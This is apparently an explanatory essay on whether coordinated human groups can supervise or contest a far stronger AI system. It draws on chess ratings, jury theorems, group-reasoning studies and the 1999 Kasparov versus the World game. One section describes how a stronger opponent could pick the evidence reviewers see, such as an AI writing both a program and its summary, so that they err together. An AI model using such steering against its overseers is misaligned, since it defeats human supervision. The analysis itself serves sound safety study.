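# Whether coordinated groups of humans can supervise or contest a far stronger AI system

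## What it means to supervise, to contest and to be far stronger

Much of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, relies on people reviewing what an AI system has done and deciding whether to accept it. This gets harder as the systems become better at the work than their reviewers, and one natural response is to use more people. No single engineer could design an airliner, but companies do. Perhaps a large, well-organised group can likewise keep control of a system that none of its members could match alone.

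No person can beat the best chess program in a fair match. Could a thousand people do it together, discussing every move? Would we learn much from the result about supervising an AI system that writes software or proves theorems? Beating a system is different from supervising it, and "stronger" can mean several things, so we need to define these terms first.

### Supervising and contesting

To *supervise* a system is to judge its work or conduct well enough to accept it, correct it or stop it. To *contest* a system is to oppose one that pursues a conflicting aim and prevent it from achieving that aim. A *coordinated group* is made up of people who share information and divide work under some rule for reaching a common decision, such as a majority vote or a captain with the final say. A thousand people who each play their own game against a program are not a coordinated group.

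A group may be able to check an answer that it could never have produced. A beginner who would lose every game to a grandmaster can still confirm that a position is checkmate, and can confirm a forced mate in two by going through the replies one at a time. Plenty of work outside chess is also easier to check than to produce. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Some AI-written mathematics is also easier to check than to produce.

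There is a little experimental support for this in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of research on how groups perform. It describes a 1932 study by Shaw, which compared individuals with groups of four on reasoning and word problems. Nobody solved the last two problems, alone or together. Yet the suggestions that groups threw out while working on them were mostly wrong ones, and the person who objected was mostly not the person who had made the suggestion. So the groups could do some checking in a place where they could do no solving. (Throwing out bad answers is only half of checking, though. The other half is recognising a good one, and on those two problems the groups never found one to recognise.)

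Checking work isn't always easier than doing it. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but finding the flaw in the drawings beforehand takes much the same skill as designing a rocket. In 2016, when the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a commentator took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but the move did much to win the game. A committee of strong players with a veto would quite likely have rejected the move, and in that case they would have been supervising the program, in a sense, while making it play worse.

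People can also lose a contest with a system even when they can check each of its outputs. A team might study each of the chess program's moves for a week and correctly conclude every time that the move is legal and sound. The team still has to find good replies of its own, perhaps forty in a row, and one bad reply can be enough to lose. Similarly, an auditor might approve every purchase a company makes in a year because each is lawful and sensibly priced, and notice only in December that together the purchases have given the company ownership of the only harbour.

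A group can win a contest without supervising anything. People who can cut the power to a data centre, for example, can stop a system without understanding it, although they lose whatever useful work it was doing. Supervisors often have powers of this kind that chess players lack, since a player can't refuse an opponent's move or demand an explanation of it. Losing at chess is therefore direct evidence about the ability to contest a stronger system, but only indirect evidence about the ability to supervise one.

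### How much is "far"?

A system is *far stronger* than a group's members if each of them, competing alone and on equal terms, would have almost no chance of beating it at the task in question. The comparison is with individuals because if the system had to be far stronger than the whole group acting together, the group would lose by definition.

Chess has a scale for such margins. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised it, and players' Elo ratings rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. For a player whose rating is *d* points below the opponent's,

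$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is 1, and the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a gap of 800 it is 1/101, about 1 percent. The stronger player's expected score is always $10^{d/400}$ times the weaker player's, so every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

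Because a draw counts as half a win, an expected score of 9 percent over a hundred games could mean nine wins and 91 losses, or eighteen draws and 82 losses. The formula gives the same score for both. The difference matters a lot for contesting, because a draw keeps the opponent from winning, and sometimes that is all a group needs.

Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human player, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The program Stockfish was rated about 3650 in November on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who play chess programs against one another. With a gap of 846 points, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.8 percent.

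That figure looks more exact than it is. The two ratings come from pools of players who never play each other, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, warns that games between computers overstate what the rating differences would be on the human scale. He suspects this is because testers start the programs from randomised openings, whereas a weaker human will often choose an opening that tends to end in a draw.

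The formula is only approximate even among humans. FIDE, the international chess federation, calculates ratings from a table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as "a close approximation" to that table. In the current table (FIDE, 2023), the weaker player's expected score drops to zero once the gap exceeds 735 points. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared FIDE's table with 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010 and found that favourites mostly scored less than their ratings predicted.

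| Rating gap | Weaker player's score by the formula | By the table of FIDE | In the games that Sonas studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20% | 20% | about 24% |
| 400 | 9% | 8% | 11.8% |
| 700 | 1.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 800 | 1% | 0% | roughly 0–2% |

The entry for 700 points rests on only 53 games, so it deserves little weight. Sonas got a good fit by shrinking every rating gap by a sixth before applying Elo's curve. Doing the same to the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish would raise Carlsen's expected score from 0.8 percent to about 1.7 percent. This is a stretch, since the players in those games were human, but it suggests that the corrections could matter only a little and that the best person would still have almost no hope in an even match with the best program.

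Under this formula, the question about the thousand players becomes how many points coordination adds to what a member could do alone. If it adds *g* points, the gap shrinks from *d* to *d* − *g*. With an initial gap of 800, a gain of 200 points raises the expected score from 1 percent to 3 percent, a gain of 400 raises it to 9 percent, and only a gain of 800 makes the match even. A group can therefore be much better than its members and still lose nearly every game.

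Ratings measure performance at one task, within one pool of players. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and at 3829 in another variant called Chess324. Each list has its own zero, so the difference doesn't mean that Stockfish plays Fischer random chess 264 points better. Nor does a chess rating measure skill at writing software, or general ability. There is also no Elo rating for checking, and the beginner who confirms the mate in two does so perfectly despite being rated 2000 points below the player who found it.

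A far stronger system also need not be stronger in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that the program wins without understanding every position better than every human does. Similarly, David Wu, who first developed the Go program KataGo, told Scientific American that such programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Being superhuman on average is enough to meet the definition of far stronger, which leaves open whether a group could find the bad cases and steer the system into them.

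### Faster, more numerous or better

A rating gap measures how often one side beats the other, but not why. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could greatly exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not prove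 a theorem however many of them worked together.

By adding members, a group of people can match a far stronger system in the amount of work it does, wherever that work divides into parts. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. Members with different training also add breadth, so a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could. But its heart surgery is about as good as its heart surgeons. Bostrom's bar for a collective superintelligence is far above every existing company, state or scientific field, because he defines it relative to what current systems can do.

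Adding people speeds up some tasks much more than others. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers in roughly a tenth of the time one person needs, but they can do almost nothing to hurry a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide concludes that a speed intelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything, because it can do the ten people's jobs one after another and lose less in communication. Diversity of knowledge might be an exception, though a fast system could also try varied approaches in turn if it has them. According to the guide's summary of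 the chapter, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, which leaves a lot of room for a speed advantage, although a system's thinking need not be faster by the same factor.

Extra members help least with quality. Suppose that every member proposes one plan, that the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, and that the group always picks the best. On average, the best of ten plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical plan, the best of a hundred about 2.5 and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in members adds less than the one before. Real groups do worse than this, because people who learned from the same books tend to propose the same plans, and because somebody has to recognise the best plan, which was also the difficulty with AlphaGo's 37th move.

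Science should show how much large numbers of people add, but the evidence is messy. One reader of the guide counted significant advances per scientist and reported that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. That reader blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read, let alone absorb, most of what others find. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), described experiments that went from fairly simple to "insanely hard" within a few years of the first paper. No one in the exchange had data to decide between these explanations. If the count is even roughly right, though, a thousandfold increase in scientists produced far less than a thousandfold increase in significant advances.

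Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could design a qualitatively smarter one. Groups of people extend their abilities in a similar way by inventing instruments and training specialists, but this takes years, and a contest with an AI system may end sooner.

### AI at the end of 2026

This question is already practical because AI systems are no longer well below the people who check them in ability. At the end of 2026, the strongest systems solve research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for decades. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little guidance, and companies run them in large teams. Supervisors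 already face work they could not have done themselves, and more of it than any one person could read. Whether such a team can do more than its members could separately is in dispute. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a blog post about an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues, treats the coming "collective superintelligence" of AI agents as the AI industry's own narrative. But people can no longer count on being the only side with large numbers, because a company with enough computers can run another copy of an AI system almost at once, while another human expert takes decades to raise and train.

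## How a group can judge better than its members

Groups can outperform their members for several unrelated reasons. Errors can cancel out, as when many people guess the weight of an ox and the overestimates offset the underestimates. Members can reject one another's mistakes before the group acts on them. Specialists can each do the part of the work they know best, and AI Impacts adds that teaching someone a task often takes less effort than leaving them to figure it out. If a problem needs an unusual idea, a larger group is more likely to include someone who has it.

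If each person independently finds the answer with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* people finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent, a hundred people have a 63 percent chance and a thousand are almost certain to succeed, but when *p* is one in a million, a thousand people have only a 0.1 percent chance. The rest of the group also has to recognise the answer. *The more the merrier?* therefore predicts that larger groups will do better on problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and may do worse on other problems, where a majority can vote down the right answer.

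### Condorcet's jury theorem

The cancelling of errors has the best-developed theory. Pooled forecasts depend on it, and so do chess games in which a crowd votes on each move. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right. Suppose that an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, has two premises:

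- Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is above one half.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right gives no information about whether another is.

Under these premises the probability that the majority is right rises with *n* and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0 instead. The probability is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

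which gives these values:

| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each of 101 votes has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the share of correct votes usually lands within five points of 60 percent, so it seldom drops below half. With more votes, the share usually lands even closer to 60 percent.

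Accuracy of 98 percent may not be enough in a contest. A team that has to make forty such choices in a row, and loses if it gets one wrong, would succeed about 45 percent of the time. That is still far better than a lone voter with 60 percent accuracy, who would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

When members differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member. If one expert is right 90 percent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 79 percent of the time, so the expert would do better alone. The spread of ability matters even when the average is fixed. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the example of three jurors with an average accuracy of 70 percent. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, but if two are infallible and the third is right 10 percent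 of the time, the majority is always right. A group that knows who its best judges are should therefore give their votes more weight, though a group facing a new kind of opponent may not know who they are.

Most real decisions also have more than two options. The theorem extends to them, and each voter can be less accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large crowd voting independently will almost surely pick the right option if each member is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, 30 percent of the voters finding the best move would be enough if no other move got more than 20 percent. But if a natural-looking blunder attracts 35 percent, a large crowd will almost surely play it instead.

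### Errors that members share

Secret ballots don't make votes independent. A hundred auditors who never meet but all read the same falsified ledger will tend to make the same mistakes. People who share training, methods or concepts also tend to share mistakes, so when one member is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when members always err alike. Suppose that *n* people estimate some quantity, that their errors have variance σ² (a measure of spread), and that every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average is then

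$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With *r* = 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent judges, a hundred to 4.8 and a thousand to 4.98. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so no crowd with that correlation is equivalent to more than five. Replacing a few members with people who think differently would help such a crowd more than doubling its size.

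The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that runs more copies of its system. Bertalanič and Fortuna had teams of up to thirty small language models debate their answers. On arithmetic word problems, thirty models that could read one another's answers gave about as much variety as 1.8 independent ones, while thirty that only reconsidered their own answers gave about as much as six. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised this limit. These models were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, but copies of any one system share the same training.

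The formula is exact for averages, but for majority votes it can be wrong in either direction. This happens in a simple model where each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes equals the square of the copying probability.

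Suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right 60 percent of the time, and that each voter copies the leader one time in ten and otherwise judges independently. The correlation between votes is then 0.01, and by the formula a crowd of any size is worth at most a hundred independent judges. But each vote is right with probability 0.64 when the leader is right and 0.54 when the leader is wrong. Both are above one half, so a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right either way.

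If members copy the leader one time in five, the correlation is still only 0.04. By the formula, the crowd is worth at most 25 independent judges, whose majority would be right 85 percent of the time. But when the leader is wrong, each vote is right with probability only 0.48, so a very large crowd always ends up agreeing with the leader and is right just 60 percent of the time, the same as a single member. Smaller crowds do better. A majority vote of 51 members is right about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for 1001 members. PsyPost's *smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making* describes a Princeton model of decisions based on several sources of information, in which accuracy likewise peaks at a small group size and then falls as the group grows.

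### When the opponent picks the evidence

In these models, misleading cases turn up by chance, but a far stronger opponent can look for them. In chess, it chooses every second move, so it can steer the game towards positions that people habitually misjudge. An AI system that writes both a program and the summary its reviewers read can choose which facts they all see. Either way, it can push each member's accuracy below one half and make the members wrong together, and then adding members makes the group's decision worse.

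A version of the jury theorem proved by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann fits this situation better than Condorcet's because it allows for circumstances in which voters are more often wrong than right. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability of circumstances in which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability of circumstances in which the two are equally likely. If people judge nine positions in ten with 60 percent accuracy and the tenth with 40 percent, a huge crowd will get the nine right and the tenth wrong, for an accuracy of 90 percent. If the opponent can arrange for half the positions to be ones that people judge with 40 percent accuracy, the crowd's accuracy falls to 50 percent, and adding voters will not raise it.

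Such an opponent doesn't refute the theorem, because it breaks the theorem's premises. The practical question is how much interference a crowd can withstand. For the opinion-leader model, Karge gives a threshold that holds even if the leader is hostile and always wrong. A large crowd stays reliable as long as the copying probability is below *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the margin by which members favour the right option over the most popular wrong one. For voters who are right 60 percent of the time, *d* is 0.2 and the threshold is one in six.

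| Voters copy a leader who is always wrong | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 98% | over 99.9% |
| one time in ten | 79% | 99% |
| one time in five | 34% | 10% |

So below the threshold a group can repair the damage by recruiting, and above it recruiting makes things worse. Better judges can tolerate more interference: with an accuracy of 80 percent the threshold rises to three in eight. (The model is generous to the group, though. It assumes that members' own judgments remain independent whenever they aren't copying, which an opponent that controls all the evidence could prevent.)

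A group can protect itself by giving its members evidence that the opponent didn't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the only case in which very large groups could approach certainty: chemists who each run their own test on a liquid add new information with every test, whereas a panel reading one report adds only new interpretations of it. But something in the liquid, such as its acidity, could still spoil all the tests at once. People reviewing an AI-written program could similarly each write their own tests instead of reading the system's test report. I expect this to help more than enlarging the panel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tests will fail independently.

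### What discussion adds

Voters in Condorcet's model never talk to each other, but members of real groups do, and their discussion spreads both good and bad arguments. Shaw's 1932 experiment suggested that spreading good arguments has a large effect. On the problems that anyone managed to solve, her groups of four succeeded much more often than individuals did, and she attributed this to how their members interacted.

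Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, showed that her results could arise without any benefit from interaction, because a group might happen to contain someone who could have solved the problem alone. If 10 percent of individuals can solve it, 34 percent of groups of four will contain a solver. Interaction may still have helped, but comparing groups with single individuals can't show that it did.

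Groups sometimes seem to do rather poorly by this stricter standard. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, 24 people got 56 percent of problems right when working alone and 74 percent when working in teams of three. If three people with that solo accuracy worked independently, at least one would be right about 92 percent of the time. The true figure must be lower, since hard problems are hard for everyone, but the teams still seem to have had some right answers that they failed to use.

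On other tasks, discussion clearly helps. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must say which ones to turn over to test an if-then rule. *Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10 percent of individuals choose correctly, and that the figure rises to about 70 percent when groups exchange reasons. Even a group of six would include someone able to solve the task alone only 47 percent of the time, so the chance of having such a member can't account for all of the improvement. It probably helps that the answer is easy to explain once someone has it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports a modest improvement when groups evaluated syllogisms.

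Groups may also be better at rejecting bad ideas than at accepting good ones. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems where they had to infer a rule. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second best at recognising the correct one. A group's strategy also matters. In *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, groups that tried to disprove their own ideas solved 72 percent of the problems, compared with 25 percent for groups that tried to confirm them.

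Seeing other people's answers without their reasons can make a group's judgment less reliable. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, who estimated facts about Swiss geography and crime in groups of twelve. Each student answered the same question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing of the others' answers, some saw the group's average and some saw everyone's estimates. The estimates of students who saw the average or the individual answers moved closer together, and these students became more confident. Their groups did not become correspondingly more accurate, so an outsider who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

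The harm depends on who influences whom. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker and colleagues tested this with real people and found that average estimates improved when everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was at the centre of the network, like the opinion leader described earlier, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

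### Are some groups generally smarter?

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports that some groups do well across many kinds of task. If so, an organisation could look for such groups and give them the hardest work. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation. A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18 with that result, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few groups.

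A second study of 152 groups of two to five people found a similar factor. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if they shared the talking more equally.

The result has not held up well outside the original team. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies with 19 separate samples of groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better* describes one failed replication with online groups, in which the average correlation between tasks was −0.05. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) found strong support for the factor in 22 studies of 1,356 groups, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 came from the team that proposed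 it. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one.

The claim that members' intelligence hardly matters looks weaker still. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of students on problems with definite answers and found a correlation of 0.65 between the members' average intelligence and the pair's score. Equal talking didn't predict success. The pairs that gained most from working together shared the talking less equally than the weakest pairs did, perhaps because the better member took the lead. The study tested only pairs, and only on reasoning problems, so social skill may matter more in larger groups with vaguer tasks.

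On one set of trick questions, the students in this experiment averaged 48 percent alone and 70 percent in pairs. If two people at 48 percent erred independently, at least one would be right about 73 percent of the time, so the pairs used nearly all the knowledge they had between them. The gain came from knowledge that one of the two already had. The checkers games in Woolley's study involved a machine, but they compared groups with other groups, so they don't show that three people together can beat an opponent that would easily beat each of them alone.

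### Can diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain conditions, a group chosen at random from a large enough pool of solvers will beat a group of the pool's individually best solvers. In their model, each solver improves a solution until stuck, then another takes over, and the group stops when nobody can improve the result. The proof assumes that all solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, that none always finds the best one alone, and that for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it.

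The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial once its assumptions are clear. The pool contains many copies of a limited number of types of solver. If the pool is large enough, its top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck in the same places. A large random group includes every type, and the theorem assumes that one of them can always make the next improvement. The theorem therefore compares a varied group with copies of one solver. Thompson also found that it was false as published and needed a further condition, that no two solutions have equal value.

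Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which the best solvers weren't all identical. Random teams of ten still beat teams of the ten best, by about two points out of a hundred. But the solvers were searching a landscape of random numbers, where doing well on one problem did little to predict doing well on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues used smoother landscapes, where skill carries over from one problem to another, and teams of the best solvers often won. Chess and programming are surely more like the smooth landscapes, since people who are good at them tend to stay good at them.

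I think Thompson is right about the theorem, and that we are left with the more ordinary point that a second expert who makes the same mistakes as the first adds little. Against a far stronger system, the most important assumption is that someone in the group can always see the next improvement. If every grandmaster in a group misjudges the same sacrifice, consulting each of them in turn won't correct the mistake.

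## What coordination added when crowds played chess champions

Internet crowds have played several games against world chess champions, voting on every move, and have mostly lost. Most of the voters were far too weak to challenge a champion on their own, but a few were strong enough. In the best-documented game, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played against "the World" in 1999. The game lasted four months and was close for most of that time.

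### How the crowd of 1999 chose its moves

Microsoft, which hosted the game on its MSN website, had reason to fear a mismatch, because in 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. So Microsoft gave the new crowd advisers and a public bulletin board where anyone could discuss the position. Four young coaches, Étienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14), each recommended a move, and the grandmaster Daniel King wrote a commentary.

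Kasparov made the first move on 21 June, on a life-size board in a New York park (Microsoft, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*, 1999). The two sides then moved on alternate days. Kasparov's move and the coaches' advice appeared at three in the afternoon, voting closed at nine the next morning, and Microsoft announced the crowd's move six hours later (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). The crowd played the move with the most votes, even without a majority. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move.

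As with the jury theorem for more than two options, such a vote can still pick a good move with many bad voters, as long as they don't all favor the same bad move. On one turn, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. Moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes got 10 percent, which was far too little to win.

Most voters did no analysis of their own. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 percent saw only the coaches' moves. Among the rest, a core of 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts on the bulletin board, where Marko was a volunteer editor who picked out the most valuable contributions. So Kasparov's real opponents were perhaps a few dozen people, and thousands of others chose between their proposals.

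### Krush's analysis tree

On the tenth move, Krush proposed a queen move that attacked two pawns at once and had not appeared in any recorded game. She had found it using a pocket chess set, then checked it with her trainers, explained it on the bulletin board and e-mailed Pähtz, who also recommended it. It won with 53 percent of the vote, and Kasparov later called it "a great move". After the vote, Microsoft asked the coaches to stop coordinating.

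As the game went on, Krush kept a public analysis tree. Such a tree starts from the position on the board and has a branch for each move the crowd might play, then a branch for each reply, and so on until someone can judge the resulting position. A move is only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply, so anyone who found a reply that refuted a move could change the whole crowd's verdict on it, whatever their own rating.

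Without a shared record, thousands of people would have examined the same few obvious moves and rediscovered the same refutations. There was much more to examine, since thirty legal moves a turn give 810,000 possible sequences of just four moves. The shared analysis tree let contributors see which lines had already failed and work on ones that nobody had examined.

Krush filled the tree with suggestions from the bulletin board, from her trainers and from the GM School, a group of Russian grandmasters in St Petersburg. Once she was at the centre of the analysis, players much stronger than her began sending her their ideas. By Krush and Regan's account, several of the crowd's best moves came from people other than Krush. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the 15th move. Alexander Khalifman, who won FIDE's world championship while the game was in progress, proposed the 18th. The 26th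 came from someone who posted as "Yasha".

The weaker players also caught mistakes by the stronger ones. On move 19 the GM School recommended a queen move, but players on the bulletin board found a flaw in its analysis, so the crowd dropped the idea. Krush and Regan later found a possible repair that nobody had studied properly because the line was already out of favour. A drawback of a shared analysis tree is that everyone abandons a branch at once when it looks bad.

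The tree also gave voters a reason to agree. Krush's recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50. On many of those 41 moves, the coaches agreed or the crowd had little choice, so the contested votes are better evidence of her influence.

| Move | Share for Krush's move | Share for its main rival | What the other coaches did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 14% | each recommended a different move |
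| 18 | 43% | 35% | all three backed the rival |
| 26 | 42.61% | 42.14% | all three backed the rival |
| 36 | 37.69% | 37.11% | two backed the rival |
| 51 | 34% | 39% | one backed the rival |
| 58 | 44% | 49% | two backed the rival, and Krush's advice arrived late |

If 5,000 people voted on move 36, the margin was about 29 votes. Participants on the bulletin board had already concluded that the rival move would lose the game.

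Some of this agreement came from trust in Krush rather than understanding. One voter recalled that by move 18 he rarely looked at the other coaches' suggestions, because he knew her move would win the vote. Krush had become an opinion leader like the one in the previous section's model, so the crowd was likely to copy her mistakes along with her good moves.

The coaches worked separately, and Marko and Haworth count their "overly-independent" recommendations among the event's faults. For chess, they seem to be right. Four people who analyse the same position alone for half a day repeat much of one another's work and then split the vote. A group searching for a move gains more from sharing what it finds than from staying independent, although independence is valuable when a group averages guesses.

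### How the crowd lost

After 50 moves, each side had just promoted a pawn to a queen, and only seven pieces remained. Kasparov's last pawn was also close to promoting. Computer analysis after the game proved that the position was a draw with best play.

The voting system then began to fail. On move 51 the crowd rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in 40 moves, and someone calling himself Jose Unodos claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible. According to Marko and Haworth, a participant named Martin Sims then disproved this by producing, by himself, 5 percent of the vote for a move that gave away the queen. On move 52 the voters overruled the bulletin board again.

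Modern endgame databases show that the crowd could still have drawn after both of those votes. The decisive mistake came on move 54, when the crowd followed Krush's recommendation to give up a pawn. She had borrowed the idea from her analysis of the line the voters had turned down on move 52. The sacrifice would have drawn with the king where she had wanted it, but it lost with the king in the corner, where it now stood. Bacrot recommended a move that would have drawn, so the crowd, like some of the teams in the previous section, had the right answer available and didn't use it.

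On move 58, Krush's e-mailed recommendation reached Microsoft late, and the crowd chose a move that members of the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. Her move would also have lost, but more slowly. Angry members then voted to give away the queen, and Microsoft threw out that result because of ballot stuffing. On 22 October, after 62 moves, Kasparov announced a forced checkmate that the program Deep Junior had found, and 51 percent voted to resign.

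Both sides used computers throughout. Marko and Haworth complain that the event had no published rules of play. Volunteers shared a chess program and endgame tables with the crowd, while Kasparov had his own programs and took advice from two strong players, Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* points out that programs were helpful in 1999 but much weaker than they are now. In the final queen endgame, their suggestions were nearly worthless.

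### Yudkowsky's argument from the 1999 game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this game to ask how capable an AI system would have to be to compete with humanity. If human abilities add up efficiently, the system has to match the combined brainpower of billions of people. If they add up badly, it can manage with much less. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues roughly as follows:

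1. The crowd played far better than its best members could have played alone, so coordination did add something.
2. It lost anyway. About five thousand brains, with some 10¹⁸ synapses (connections between neurons), failed to beat one brain with 10¹⁴.
3. People can't copy skill. Thousands of weak voters had no way to acquire the ability of the strongest player among them, as copies of an AI system could.
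4. People can't copy states of mind either. Someone who had understood a position couldn't pass that understanding to a hundred others, have each explore a different variation and then merge the results. They had only words.
5. Human numbers therefore scale badly against a single mind whose parts communicate quickly, and an AI system might outcompete humanity with far less than humanity's total brainpower.

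Nobody measured how the crowd compared with its best members, so the opening premise is a guess. Each voter had most of a day per move and could look up openings and try out moves on a board. A player in an ordinary tournament game has minutes per move and must recall openings and work out moves in their head. One strong player new to e-mail chess reported trouble with opponents he could have beaten blindfolded in a normal game. Some of the crowd's strength probably came from the slow pace. To separate the effect of pace from that of coordination, someone like Khalifman would have had to play Kasparov alone with the same time and computers.

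The count of brains is also misleading, because most of the five thousand did little except pick a coach to follow. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that human attempts to scale up are typically unfair in this way. He has a point, since any real company or government also has few experts and many other people. But then the game shows only that adding thousands of unskilled voters helps little. Adding a thousand grandmasters might have helped much more. Kasparov was not a single brain either, since he had two advisers and a computer.

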